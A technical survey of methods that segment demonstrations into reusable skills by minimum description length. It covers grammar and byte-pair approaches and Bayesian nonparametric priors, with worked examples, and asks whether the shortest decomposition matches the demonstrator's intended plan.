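# Choosing task decompositions by description length, and whether the shortest one is the intended one

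## What does it mean to describe a demonstration compactly?

A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions recorded while a person or a program does a task. If someone guides a robot arm through putting a cup into a drawer, the recording holds the camera images and the movement of every joint. It usually doesn't label the steps a person would name, such as picking up the cup, opening the drawer and placing the cup inside. Most robot datasets have one instruction for the whole task and no labels for the steps, as Wei, Wang and colleagues point out in *RoboAtom* (2026).

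A task decomposition divides a task into subtasks, which may themselves contain smaller subtasks. A segmentation cuts one demonstration into consecutive stretches and assigns each to a subtask. A skill is a reusable behaviour that carries out one subtask and then stops. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards, researchers call a skill an option. Researchers look for skills in old demonstrations mainly to speed up learning on new tasks. A program that can choose "go to the object and pick it up" as a single move has far fewer sequences to try than one that must choose every step.

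The recording alone does not determine how to divide the task into skills, so one family of methods selects the skills that give the shortest description of the demonstrations. Establishing whether the demonstrator had the same division in mind requires separate evidence.

### Why accuracy cannot choose

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Options via Compression* that choosing skills only to maximise likelihood cannot exclude two degenerate solutions. Likelihood here is the probability that the model gives to the recorded actions. One skill can replay an entire demonstration, or every skill can last a single time step, which merely renames the original actions. Both solutions fit the data perfectly but are not much use on a new task.

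Many segmentations lie between those extremes. A demonstration of n actions has n − 1 places to cut, so there are 2^(n−1) possible segmentations, or 2,048 for twelve actions. If each segment gets its own skill, every one of these segmentations replays the recording exactly. More data doesn't by itself resolve this ambiguity, because a long enough list of skills will reproduce any set of recordings.

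This happens in practice too. Jiang and colleagues trained two existing methods on likelihood alone, using a simulated grid in which an agent collects objects in a given order. Both methods learned to reconstruct the demonstrations, but each skill they learned produced only a single action, so the skills just reproduced the original action set.

### Counting symbols

A small example shows how length separates divisions that fit equally well. Suppose there are four primitive actions, a, b, c and d. A demonstrator has two routines, X = abac and Y = dbdc, and produces three demonstrations: XYX, YXY and XXY. An observer sees only the actions:

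```
abacdbdcabac
dbdcabacdbdc
abacabacdbdc
```

To write these down, take a language with eight symbols: the four actions, three names for skills, and an end marker. Eight equally long symbols need 3 bits each, since 2³ = 8. A description first spells out the skills in a fixed order of names, closing each definition with the end marker, and then gives the demonstrations, closing each of those the same way. (The recipient must also know how many definitions to expect. That costs the same whatever the division, so the count can ignore it.)

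| Division | Symbols for definitions | Symbols for demonstrations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action by action | 0 | 39 | 39 symbols, 117 bits |
| X and Y as skills | 10 | 12 | 22 symbols, 66 bits |
| One skill per demonstration | 39 | 6 | 45 symbols, 135 bits |

Each demonstration takes twelve symbols and an end marker when written action by action. With X and Y defined, it takes three names and an end marker, and the two definitions add five symbols each. Defining one skill per demonstration makes the description longer than using no skills, because it must still list every action and also include the names.

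In this language, defining a skill of ℓ actions takes ℓ + 1 symbols and each use saves ℓ − 1, so k uses save k(ℓ − 1) − (ℓ + 1) symbols in all. X occurs five times and saves 10 symbols, and Y occurs four times and saves 7, so together they shorten the description from 39 symbols to 22. A four-action skill shortens the description only if it is used at least twice, and a two-action skill only if it is used at least four times. A skill that occurs once always lengthens the description by two symbols, however natural a part of the task it may be.

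If definitions may contain the names of other skills, we can add a third skill, Z = XY, to the shortest description in the table. Defining Z takes three symbols, and using it removes one from each demonstration, so the total is still 22. The shortest description therefore need not be unique, and a small change to the demonstrations is enough to make it differ from the demonstrator's two routines.

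### Code length and probability

Choosing 3 bits a symbol amounted to making an assumption about probabilities. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains the connection through prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends without separators. The codewords 0, 10 and 11 form such a code. Few outcomes can have short codewords, since at most two can have one bit and at most four can have two bits. High probabilities are limited in the same way, since at most two outcomes can have a probability of one half or more.

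The Kraft inequality makes the parallel between code lengths and probabilities exact. A prefix code with codeword lengths L(z) exists if and only if the sum of 2^(−L(z)) over all outcomes z is at most 1. Probabilities also sum to at most 1, so every distribution P has a matching code with lengths −log₂ P(z), up to rounding, and every code has a matching distribution. For example, an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit.

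Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle of choosing the model that gives the shortest total description. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, in a paper called *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description*, and gave it the form of a two-part code. Write H for the hypothesis (here the list of skills) and D for the data (the demonstrations). The principle then selects the H that minimises

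L(H) + L(D | H),

the bits for the model plus the bits for the data once the recipient has the model. For X and Y the two parts are 30 and 36 bits. Action-by-action writing puts all 117 bits into the second part. One skill per demonstration puts 117 into the first and leaves 18 in the second. Looking only at how well the model explains the data means looking only at the second part, and there the worst of the three divisions has the best score.

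Since lengths are negative log probabilities, L(D | H) equals −log P(D | H), the negative log likelihood, and one can read L(H) as −log P(H), the negative log of a prior probability. The sum is then

−log P(H) − log P(D | H) = −log [P(H) P(D | H)].

By Bayes' theorem, the product in the brackets is proportional to P(H | D), the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. The hypothesis that gives the shortest two-part description is therefore also the most probable one. In the example, the description that uses X and Y is 51 bits shorter than the one written action by action, which corresponds to odds of 2⁵¹ (more than two quadrillion) to 1 in favor of the division into X and Y.

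Psychologists have applied the same conversion to human plans. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (Correa, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023), people steered a cartoon robot by writing small programs with subroutines, and the description length was the number of instructions. One program of 13 instructions made the robot perform 18 actions. The MDL prior gives a program a probability proportional to exp(−length), so each extra instruction divides the probability by about 2.7, which is equivalent to adding 1.44 bits. A program either completes the task or fails, so the likelihood is 1 or 0, and L(H) alone determines how the programs that work are ranked.

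L(H) is also the part of the sum most open to dispute. Grünwald argues that there is only one reasonable choice of L(D | H) for a hypothesis that defines probabilities. But L(H) can be very large under one code and quite short under another, so the procedure is in danger of becoming arbitrary. What counts as short depends on the description language, the set of symbols and rules used to write skills and demonstrations. In the XY example, one could replace the flat 3 bits with codes fitted to how often each symbol occurs, using one code for the definitions and another for the demonstrations. The three totals then fall to about 87, 42 and 98 bits, not counting the bits needed to state the frequencies. Their order stays the same here, where the gaps are wide, but it might change if the totals were closer. Even odds of quadrillions to one therefore deserve no more trust than the description language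 used to calculate them.

The two-part code is the oldest version of MDL. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) sets out a more general form, which represents each family of models γ by a single distribution p̄ and minimises −log π(γ) − log p̄(D), where π is a distribution over the families. One choice for p̄ is the Bayesian marginal likelihood, ∫ p_θ(D) w(θ) dθ, which averages the probability of the data over all parameter settings θ, weighted by a prior w. This form needs no separate penalty for complexity. Because p̄ must sum to 1 over all possible datasets, a family flexible enough to fit almost anything has to spread its probability thinly. For a regular family with k parameters and n data points, the extra code length above the best fit grows as (k/2) log n. The same averaging can run over segmentations. Once X is in the library, a writer could still spell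 out abac, but the two-part code counts only the shorter version. Adding up the probabilities of every way of writing the three demonstrations reduces their code length from 36 bits to 35.97. This gain is trivial, but it would be larger if many segmentations were nearly as good as the best. Other choices for p̄ include the normalised maximum likelihood code, which does best in the worst case, and prequential codes, which predict each observation from the earlier ones.

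MDL and Bayesian inference may involve the same calculation but interpret the result differently. Grünwald and Roos write that a high prior on a model means, to a Bayesian, that the model is likely, while in MDL it may mean only that the model is useful, in the sense that one hopes for decent predictions from a small sample. Grünwald describes the preference for simple models as a strategy that does not rest on believing simple models are more often true. Rissanen went further and wanted to keep any "true state of nature" out of the theory. On this reading, a researcher who finds X and Y by compression has found a regularity in the recordings but made no claim about anyone's plan.

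Consistency partly connects the two readings. Grünwald asks, as a sanity check, that any MDL method be consistent, meaning that if one of the candidate distributions generated the data, the method should find it given enough data. This helps when the demonstrator's plan affects the statistics of the recordings, but it cannot separate two plans that yield the same recordings equally often. For example, a demonstrator who thinks of X as two moves, ab and then ac, produces the same strings as one who thinks of it as a single routine, so collecting more strings will not distinguish the two plans.

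### The intended decomposition and its stand-ins

The intended decomposition consists of the subtasks that the demonstrator actually planned with, as far as researchers can observe them or the demonstrator can report them. Researchers see behaviour as a flat sequence of actions, and Correa and colleagues note that psychologists usually infer the hierarchy from indirect signs, such as slower responses or more errors at the transitions between parts of a sequence. But testing a segmentation method requires definite reference boundaries, which are the cut points counted as correct. These boundaries come from three kinds of source, which differ in how closely they reflect the demonstrator's plan.

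The first is the program that generated the data. In one dataset that Jiang and colleagues built, each sequence strings together six patterns, and each pattern is three frames of yellow, blue or green, drawn with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The true cuts are known exactly, but not all of them are visible. Two neighbouring patterns have the same colour 36 per cent of the time, and the reference then has a boundary in the middle of six identical frames, which can be inferred only from the regular pattern length. For the object-collecting grid, the same researchers scored against what they call a natural decomposition, with one part for each trip to an object and its pick-up. The demonstrations came from a breadth-first search, which explores action sequences in order of length. This division is sensible, but it is the researchers' reading of the task, and with generated data the "intention"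 is that of whoever designed the test.

Annotators' labels usually stand in for recordings of real activity, and they depend heavily on instructions. Wei and colleagues applied one set of rules, with 29 skill categories, to 1.45 million robot recordings. A new segment starts only when the dominant skill changes, and preparation or repositioning of the arm goes into the neighbouring segment, even if the operator thought of it as a separate step. The older labels they reused followed other conventions, and some grouped several rounds of picking up and placing blocks into one segment. Annotators labelled only reference examples, and a program transferred the segment boundaries to other executions of the same task. Reviewers checked 100 of the program's results and found every subtask right in 69. Wei and colleagues then ran further rounds of correction, but they acknowledge that some transitions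 allow several reasonable boundaries and that annotators can label the same execution inconsistently because they read it differently.

Videos of everyday activity raise the same difficulty. Shou and colleagues (2021), in *Generic Event Boundary Detection*, asked people to mark boundaries "1 level deeper" than the event that the whole video shows. They gave examples but did not define a level precisely, and concluded that people can reliably agree on the boundaries. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?*, nevertheless call event boundaries inherently subjective, and describe how the benchmark allows for that. It includes only videos that several people annotated consistently enough, and it scores a method by comparing its boundaries with each annotator's separately and counting the best match. A method can therefore earn full marks by matching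 one annotator even where another divided the video differently, and there need be no single set of human boundaries to recover. Even boundaries that all the annotators agreed on would describe how the activity looks from outside.

Plans that people write down or report come closest to the definition. The robot-programming study belongs here, since a subroutine is a part that the participant chose to name. But two features of the study bias its evidence toward short programs. Participants earned a larger bonus for shorter programs, as the researchers note. The researchers also rewrote 52 per cent of the 1,668 programs before the analysis, so that more of them would match programs generated by their models. In 28 per cent of all programs, the rewriting replaced subroutines that participants had called only once with the subroutines' contents. Participants had chosen to name these parts even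 though compression can never justify a subroutine used only once.

The alternative is to ask people for their subgoals. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023), 806 participants learned their way around a network of locations over 30 trips, then answered several forms of the question. One asked for a location "you would visit along the way" from A to B, another asked which location the participant would set as a subgoal, and a third asked where the participant would like to be able to teleport. Pooled over participants, the first two gave almost identical results, with a correlation of 0.98 across locations, while the teleportation answers correlated with either at only 0.58. The wording therefore matters somewhat, and agreement between questions is weaker evidence than agreement with behaviour. The study also compared the answers with behaviour,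 using trips where several routes were equally short and the participant had taken one of them. The subgoal that people named when asked for one directly lay on the route they had taken 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent for a random choice among the shortest routes. The difference is statistically solid but small. Because the questions came after the trips, some answers may also be plans that participants made up in response to the question and had not used while travelling.

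## How do dictionary and grammar methods find subtasks?

The XY example started with three proposed divisions to compare. A method for real recordings must also generate the candidates, and there are far too many possible sets of skills to try them all. Dictionary and grammar methods treat each demonstration as a string of symbols and narrow the search to stretches that recur. They replace each of these stretches with a name, and the named stretches become the skills.

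### Early algorithms

An early attempt to find skills by description length used rewards instead of demonstrations. Thrun and Schwartz (1994), in *Finding Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, presented an algorithm called SKILLS, which learns several related tasks at once. In SKILLS, a skill is a table that gives one action for each state in some region, and several tasks can share it. The algorithm minimises

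E = performance loss + η × description length,

where η sets the price of a byte. Writing a separate policy for each task (a rule that gives an action for every state) takes one byte per state and task. Two tasks that share a skill need only one byte between them for each state it covers. But both must then take the same action there, which may send one of them on a detour.

Thrun and Schwartz tried this in a grid of three connected rooms, with four tasks that each led from one corner to the opposite one. Each step carried a penalty of one unit and η was 1.2, so sharing a state between two tasks was worthwhile if the shared action added less than 1.2 steps to them in total. When allowed two skills, the algorithm learned one that leads to the left door and one that leads to the right door. Each skill ends at its door because the two tasks that share it then need to go in opposite directions.

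The doors look like natural places to divide the task. With six skills, however, the door skills shrank to the space between the doors, and four new skills led out of the corners. The formula gives no way to choose which number of skills is better, because it treats that number as fixed and has no penalty for adding a skill.

SKILLS finds only what different tasks have in common in the same state. As Thrun and Schwartz note, it cannot represent a skill that is useful several times within one task, such as climbing a staircase. Grammar builders look for exactly this kind of repetition. A grammar, in this sense, is a list of rules that each replace a name with a string. Nevill-Manning and Witten (1997), in *Identifying Hierarchical Structure in Sequences*, described a fast grammar builder called Sequitur, which enforces two constraints:

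- no pair of adjacent symbols appears more than once in the grammar;
- every rule is used more than once.

Sequitur reads one symbol at a time and repairs any violation immediately. In the demonstration abacdbdcabac, it adds the rule A → ab when it reaches the second ab. The next symbol makes Aa a repeated pair, so Sequitur adds B → Aa. A now occurs only inside B, so Sequitur deletes A's rule and rewrites B as B → aba. The next symbol extends this rule to abac, which is the demonstrator's routine X.

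Running Sequitur on all three demonstrations from the XY example, with markers between them, gives this grammar (with the rules renamed for readability):

```
demonstrations → X R | R Y | X X Y
R → Y X
X → abac
Y → dbdc
```

The grammar contains both routines and a third unit, YX, that the demonstrator did not have. In the description language used earlier, this grammar takes 23 symbols, one more than a grammar with only X and Y, because a two-symbol rule used only twice adds more symbols than it removes. Sequitur's constraints remove repetition, which isn't quite the same as minimising the total description.

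In *Detecting Sequential Structure*, Nevill-Manning and Witten propose Sequitur for programming by demonstration, where a computer learns a procedure from a user's actions. They treat repeated strings as subtasks. They had no recordings of user actions, so they tested Sequitur on other sequences, including a Thomas Hardy novel. Text is a useful test because we know which words the writer used. Many of Sequitur's rules matched words or phrases, but it also divided "a small" into "a s" and "mall".

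They trace such mistakes to Sequitur's greedy processing, which forms a rule as soon as a pair repeats, before reading what comes next. The result can depend on the direction of reading. Read from left to right, the string bcdbcdbcefacef yields the units bc, bcd and ef, while reading from right to left yields bcd and cef, and a smaller grammar. A second pass that revises earlier rules produced 20 per cent more complete words in the novel. It also shortened the grammar in their small examples, so better compression and more recognisable units went together here.

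The same experiment shows how much the description language matters. The novel's grammar gives no compression when written out as plain text, so a researcher who counted only the plain text would conclude that the novel has no structure worth naming. Nevill-Manning and Witten compressed the novel to 42.6 per cent of its original size by giving common symbols short codes, and to 35.3 per cent by sending each rule's contents at its first use.

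Re-Pair, which Larsson and Moffat introduced in 1999, largely avoids the dependence on reading direction by working on the whole sequence at once. It replaces every occurrence of the most frequent adjacent pair with a new symbol, and repeats this until no pair occurs twice. Researchers who study skills have mostly used a similar method, byte-pair encoding, which stops once the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

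### Merging the most frequent pairs

Philip Gage published byte-pair encoding in 1994 as a way to compress files, and developers of language models now use it to build vocabularies of word fragments. The three demonstrations of the XY example contain 33 adjacent pairs. The pairs ab, ba and ac occur five times each, db, bd and dc four times, and ca and cd three times. Breaking ties in favour of the pair that comes first, the merges go as follows:

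| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | First demonstration afterwards | Symbols in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | a b a c d b d c a b a c | 36 |
| 1 | a + b | 5 | ab a c d b d c ab a c | 31 |
| 2 | ab + a | 5 | aba c d b d c aba c | 26 |
| 3 | aba + c | 5 | abac d b d c abac | 21 |
| 4 | d + b | 4 | abac db d c abac | 17 |
| 5 | db + d | 4 | abac dbd c abac | 13 |
| 6 | dbd + c | 4 | abac dbdc abac | 9 |
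| 7 | abac + dbdc | 3 | abacdbdc abac | 6 |

After six merges the vocabulary contains X and Y, along with the fragments ab, aba, db and dbd. The seventh merge joins X and Y into one unit. The pair counts don't show that merging should stop after the sixth. A pair's frequency shows how many symbols a merge would remove from the demonstrations, but not how many bits it would add for defining the new unit and choosing among a longer list of names. Merging by frequency therefore only approximates the shortest total description.

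Using this on a robot requires first turning its movements into symbols, because two recordings rarely contain exactly the same movement. *PRISE* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network to give each action one of ten codes, using the camera images as context. The training favours codes that, together with the current state, are enough to reconstruct the movement and predict the next state. Byte-pair encoding then expanded the ten codes into a vocabulary of 200 units, which serve as skills. To run a skill, the robot goes through the skill's codes in a fixed order, and a decoder turns each code into a movement that suits the current images.

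Zheng and colleagues built the vocabulary from 50 human-guided demonstrations of each of 90 simulated tasks. They then gave the robot five demonstrations of each of eight new tasks, and its average success rate was 9.2 per cent higher than with the best competing method. This is good evidence that recurring code sequences help with imitation, but it doesn't show where one subtask ends and the next begins, because PRISE doesn't produce a single segmentation. At every time step, the training target is the longest unit that matches the codes from that step onward, so a step in the middle of one skill can also be the start of another.

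Yunis, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Subwords as Skills*, used a simpler method that ignored the observations. For a four-legged robot in a maze, they sorted the recorded actions into 16 clusters and ran byte-pair encoding on the cluster labels. As skills, they kept the first 16 units of exactly ten actions that the merging produced. Finding the skills took about three seconds, while two neural methods needed roughly 2 and 36 hours. The robot received a reward only on reaching the goal, and it explored far more of the maze with these skills than with those from the neural methods.

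Yunis and colleagues chose the length of ten to match one of those competing methods, so that the comparison would be fair. A subtask that takes four actions will therefore normally be missing from the library, however often it occurs. The skills are useful for exploring, but we can learn little about the task from their boundaries.

### Charging for the dictionary

A more faithful use of description length checks every merge against the total. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, did this for language-model agents, which act in text-based environments by writing commands. The recordings are the agent's own successful attempts, and handwritten rules translate each command into a general action type. ALFWorld, a simulated household, has five types: explore, take, transport, transform and deliver. An agent that puts a clean ladle on a countertop might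 produce

explore, explore, take, transport, transform, transport, deliver.

The dictionary C always contains the single action types and may add phrases of up to L = 4 types. With K action types, storing a phrase p takes |p| log₂ K + log₂ L bits. Rewriting an attempt takes log₂ |C| bits for each phrase it uses, where |C| is the number of entries. For n successful attempts s₁ to sₙ, the two-part code is

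(1/n) Σₚ (|p| log₂ K + log₂ L) + (1/n) Σᵢ seg(sᵢ, C) log₂ |C|,

where seg(s, C) is the smallest number of phrases that covers s exactly.

With single types only, the ladle sequence takes 7 × log₂ 5, or about 16.3 bits. Suppose we add explore–take, transport–transform and transport–deliver, three phrases that Xu and colleagues report finding. The dictionary then has eight entries, so each takes 3 bits, and four of them cover the sequence in 12 bits. Storing the three phrases takes about 19.9 bits, so adding them shortens the total description once the agent has produced five attempts like this one.

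Xu and colleagues calculate seg by dynamic programming, which avoids trying every possible way to cut the sequence. They work from left to right and store the smallest number of phrases that can cover the sequence up to each position. For the next position, they consider every phrase that could end there, add one to the number stored where that phrase would begin, and store the smallest result. In the ladle example, the stored numbers are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4.

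Choosing the dictionary is harder. It is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best one. Xu and colleagues propose the most frequent merges first, as in byte-pair encoding, but accept a merge only if it shortens the total description. They compared this greedy method with exhaustive search on about 200 short random sequences, in groups of ten. It came within 0.14 per cent of the shortest description among dictionaries that keep all the single types, and found 99 per cent of the longer phrases that exhaustive search found.

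They also ran a search that could drop single types when longer phrases made them unnecessary. The description became only 3.3 per cent shorter, but just 66 per cent of its longer phrases also appeared in the greedy result. Two dictionaries can be nearly equal in length and still divide behaviour quite differently. Random sequences have no intended parts, so the choice may be clearer in real behaviour, but a slightly shorter description is weak evidence for a particular set of subtasks.

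A theorem in the same paper limits how much worse a dictionary can do, for a fixed agent, on future successes than on the sample that produced it. With the eight-entry dictionary above and 256 independent successes, the gap is at most 0.27 at 95 per cent confidence, on a scale where 1 is the longest possible description. The theorem covers only code length, so a dictionary could satisfy it without containing any phrase the agent planned with.

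The dictionary is then used to calculate the agent's reward during training. A success earns 10 points minus 10 × seg(s, C)/T, where T is the step limit, and a failure carries no penalty. With a limit of 50 steps, the ladle attempt earns 9.2 points if four phrases cover it and 8.6 if it needs seven. After each update, the agent makes new attempts, and the method extracts a new dictionary from these and a store of earlier successes. Xu and colleagues compared this with training on success alone and with a plain penalty on the number of steps, using small language models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

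| Training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | Cooking game | Arithmetic puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 84.3 | 79.9 | 75.0 | 68.5 |
| Penalty on steps | 96.4 | 91.8 | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| Penalty on phrases | 97.1 | 93.3 | 81.7 | 80.4 |
| Penalty on phrases, no stored successes | 93.6 | 89.6 | 83.5 | 68.9 |

In ALFWorld, nearly all of the gain comes from discouraging wasted steps. The phrase penalty beats the step penalty by one scene out of 140 in one comparison and two out of 134 in the other. The cooking game gives much better evidence for reusable phrases. There, the step penalty led agents to cook already-cooked ingredients whenever the cookbook mentioned cooking, and burned food accounted for 74 per cent of their failures.

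The benefit also depends on the handwritten action types. When Xu and colleagues assigned the types at random in the arithmetic puzzle, the phrase penalty reached only 75.2 per cent, below the plain step penalty. The types already contain much human judgement about what the parts of a task are, and compression relies on that judgement.

Frequent behaviour can also crowd out rare behaviour. On the hard recipes in the cooking game, success rose from 9.0 to 18.5 per cent when the researchers removed the store of earlier successes, which easy recipes had dominated. The settings also seem to shape some phrases. One ALFWorld phrase is four explore steps in a row, which Xu and colleagues match to a systematic search routine. But four is the maximum phrase length, so the phrase probably doesn't end where a search ends.

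We can't infer the agent's plan from the final dictionary, because training rewards the agent for acting in ways that the dictionary can describe briefly. If the dictionary fits the agent's behavior well afterwards, that is partly a result of the training.

### Building a grammar from learned labels

Handwritten action types aren't available for raw video, so HiSD, the system introduced in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026), learns the labels first and then builds a grammar. It uses only observations, without actions or rewards, but the user must supply the maximum number of skills.

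In the first stage, HiSD assigns each video frame to one of the skills by minimising the sum of three terms. The first measures how poorly the frame's features match the skill's typical appearance. The second discourages rapid switching by penalising different labels on nearby frames. The third penalises overall skill use that departs from a target distribution, which is typically uniform. Skills may still be absent from an episode or occur in any order.

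HiSD then collapses each run of identical labels into one symbol. It joins all the episodes into a single string, with a marker between consecutive episodes, and runs Sequitur on the result. No rule may contain a marker, so no skill can span two episodes. The grammar gives each episode a tree, with the learned labels at the bottom and larger routines above them.

Harvey and colleagues tested HiSD on two games in which players gather materials and craft tools. For the two-dimensional game Craftax, a planning program produced 500 episodes for each of four tasks. For Minecraft, an existing AI player produced 500 longer and messier episodes of collecting two stone blocks. A separate program set the reference boundaries by tracking inventory changes and interactions with objects. In Minecraft, it used either 44 detailed labels or 14 broader ones.

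The main measure is mean intersection over union. For each skill, this is the number of frames that both the method and the reference assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it. These ratios are then averaged over skills. The comparison methods, OMPN and CompILE, are neural networks that also received the actions and the correct order of subtasks. The table averages two versions of the measure, one that matches labels within each episode and one that matches them across the whole dataset.

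| Task | Overlap, HiSD | Overlap, OMPN | Overlap, CompILE | Different trees, reference / HiSD | Average tree size, reference / HiSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone, any order | 63% | 75% | 76% | 9 / 9 | 6.0 / 4.7 |
| Stone pickaxe, fixed order | 66% | 30% | 45% | 1 / 36 | 9.0 / 13.4 |
| Stone pickaxe, varied order | 59% | 27% | 32% | 7 / 47 | 11.9 / 12.8 |
| Mixed goals | 62% | 49% | 56% | 5 / 13 | 5.7 / 8.1 |
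| Minecraft, 44 labels | 31% | 14% | 6% | 293 / 500 | 22.7 / 283.3 |
| Minecraft, 14 labels | 38% | 14% | 6% | 151 / 500 | 21.4 / 83.9 |

HiSD outperforms its competitors on every task except the simplest, and does so with less help. However, its performance depends on the number of skills. In a single run on the fixed-order pickaxe task, the overlap was 78 per cent with five skills, the correct number. It was 40 per cent with four, 47 per cent with six and 76 per cent with seven.

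The overlap scores do not measure the quality of the grammar, because the labelling stage places every boundary before Sequitur starts. Sequitur can group neighbouring segments but cannot move a boundary. The labelling stage minimises visual mismatch and switching, not description length, so good overlap is not evidence that the shortest description finds the right boundaries.

The trees are only a limited test of the grammar, because Harvey and colleagues produced the reference trees by running the same version of Sequitur on the reference labels. A match shows that similar labels lead to similar trees, but it doesn't show whether a person would group the segments that way.

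In the fixed-order pickaxe task, every episode has the same segments in the same order, so Sequitur turns the whole episode into a single rule and finds no smaller routines within it. The resulting reference tree has nine nodes (a root, one rule and seven segments). A demonstrator might well think of making the wooden pickaxe as a separate part of the job, but a grammar can detect that part only if it also occurs in some other combination. HiSD produced deeper trees for this task. The extra layers must come from labelling errors, because the order of subtasks never varied, though Harvey and colleagues describe the deeper trees as informative.

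Harvey and colleagues also tested whether the grammar helps agents learn a new task, which was to craft a wooden pickaxe in Craftax. They trained a controller for each skill on demonstrations with recorded actions, and let larger routines run their parts in sequence. With all 500 episodes available for training the controllers, agents that could use the routines learned faster and more steadily than agents with only the individual skills, but both groups reached the same final average reward, 0.97 out of 1.

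With fewer episodes, the routines could hurt performance. At 200 episodes, agents with individual skills averaged 0.84 and those with routines averaged 0.11, while at 300 the averages were 0.74 and 0.96. Results varied widely between runs, but the pattern makes sense because a routine fails if any of its parts fails. In Minecraft, agents with routines collected a log in half of their attempts, more often than agents with individual skills, while agents with skills from the reference labels always succeeded. The grammar helps agents learn once the individual skills work reliably, even if the routines don't match anyone's plan.

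### What the strings leave out

Methods that work on strings need discrete symbols, and converting actions into symbols determines part of the decomposition before any compression begins. Two ways of reaching for a cup can count as the same skill only if they receive the same symbols. Finer symbols preserve more detail but make repeats rarer. When Zheng and colleagues raised the number of distinct symbols from 10 to 40, the skills became shorter and merging helped less.

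The repeats must also be exact, because one wrong label turns two performances of the same routine into different strings. This happened in Minecraft with 44 labels, where HiSD's trees were more than twelve times the size of the reference trees. Harvey and colleagues suggest replacing Sequitur with a probabilistic grammar, which could assign probabilities to several readings of a noisy sequence.

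A fixed string also cannot adapt to the current state. Suppose a person guides a gripper forward until it touches a drawer handle. This may take three steps from nearby and eight from farther away, so the same skill produces two different strings. HiSD avoids this problem by collapsing runs of identical labels. PRISE adjusts each movement to the camera images but keeps the order and number of codes fixed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting error grows with the length of the skill if the demonstrator was reacting to events. Yunis and colleagues' skills run to the end whatever happens, which the researchers say may make exploration inefficient and unsafe.

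Skills that react to the state need something richer than a string, such as a neural network. The tables in SKILLS (1994) could also represent such skills because they listed an action for each state they covered, but a separate entry for every state is practical only in a world as small as a grid of rooms.

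## How do Bayesian nonparametric priors decide how many subtasks there are?

SKILLS and HiSD both required the user to set the number of skills, and HiSD's results got much worse when that number was off by one. A nonparametric prior is a probability distribution over models that does not fix the number of skills in advance, so a researcher can compare an explanation that uses five skills with one that uses six. Despite the name, these models do have parameters, in principle infinitely many, but any finite set of demonstrations uses only some of them. The skills also need not be strings, so they can react to the state.

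### The reuse rule

The most common prior of this kind is the Dirichlet process. Suppose a demonstrator has chosen a skill n times so far, and skill k on n_k of those occasions. The next choice is

- an existing skill k with probability n_k/(n + α), or
- a new skill with probability α/(n + α).

The number α is the concentration parameter. The content of a new skill comes from a base distribution H over all possible skills. Statisticians call the rule the Chinese restaurant process, because they picture customers who tend to join fuller tables.

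The rule is also a code, because a choice with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. With α = 1 and nine past choices, six of one skill and three of another, choosing the first skill again takes 0.74 bits, choosing the second takes 1.74, and starting a new skill takes 3.32. Defining the new skill adds −log₂ H(skill) bits. A four-action definition took 15 bits in the XY example, so a new skill there would take a little over 18 bits in total.

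The demonstrations in that example were XYX, YXY and XXY. With α = 1, the nine choices cost:

| Choice | X | Y | X | Y | X | Y | X | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 3/7 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Bits | 0 | 1 | 1.58 | 2 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.22 | 1 | 1.58 |

The total is 11.3 bits. The flat code took 27 bits for the same nine names, partly because it also kept codewords for single actions and an end marker. Any other order of five Xs and four Ys would cost the same 11.3 bits. The probability of sorting n choices into t skills depends only on how often each skill occurs:

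α^t × (n₁ − 1)! × … × (n_t − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + n − 1)],

which is 4! × 3!/9! = 1/2520 here.

The user has to set α, or give it a prior of its own, instead of setting the number of skills. With the history of six and three, a new skill takes 6.5 bits at α = 0.1 and 0.93 bits at α = 10. The expected number of skills also depends on the amount of data. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) gives it as the sum of α/(α + i − 1) for i from 1 to N, which grows roughly as α log N. At α = 1, the expected number is about 5 skills in 100 choices and about 10 in 10,000.

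### Skills that follow one another

The reuse rule ignores order, but people open a drawer before they put something in it. A hidden Markov model represents order. It assumes that one unobserved skill is active at each time step, and a table gives the probability of each next skill given the current one. If the number of skills is unlimited, each row of this table can have its own Dirichlet process, but the rows must share one set of skills. Otherwise the skill that follows "open the drawer" could never be the same as the one that follows "pick up the cup".

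The hierarchical Dirichlet process hidden Markov model, or HDP-HMM, provides this common stock. Tanwani and Calinon (2016), in *Small Variance Asymptotics for Non-Parametric Online Robot Learning*, write it in roughly this form:

```
β   ~ GEM(γ)             overall popularity of every skill
π_i ~ DP(α, β)           what tends to follow skill i
z_t ~ π_i, i = z_(t−1)   the skill active at time t
y_t ~ F(θ_k), k = z_t    the movement observed at time t
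```

GEM stands for Griffiths, Engen and McCloskey, and the distribution can be pictured as breaking up a stick of length 1. The first skill gets a random fraction of the stick, the second gets a random fraction of the remainder, and this continues indefinitely. Each fraction comes from a Beta(1, γ) distribution, which has mean 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 1, the expected shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

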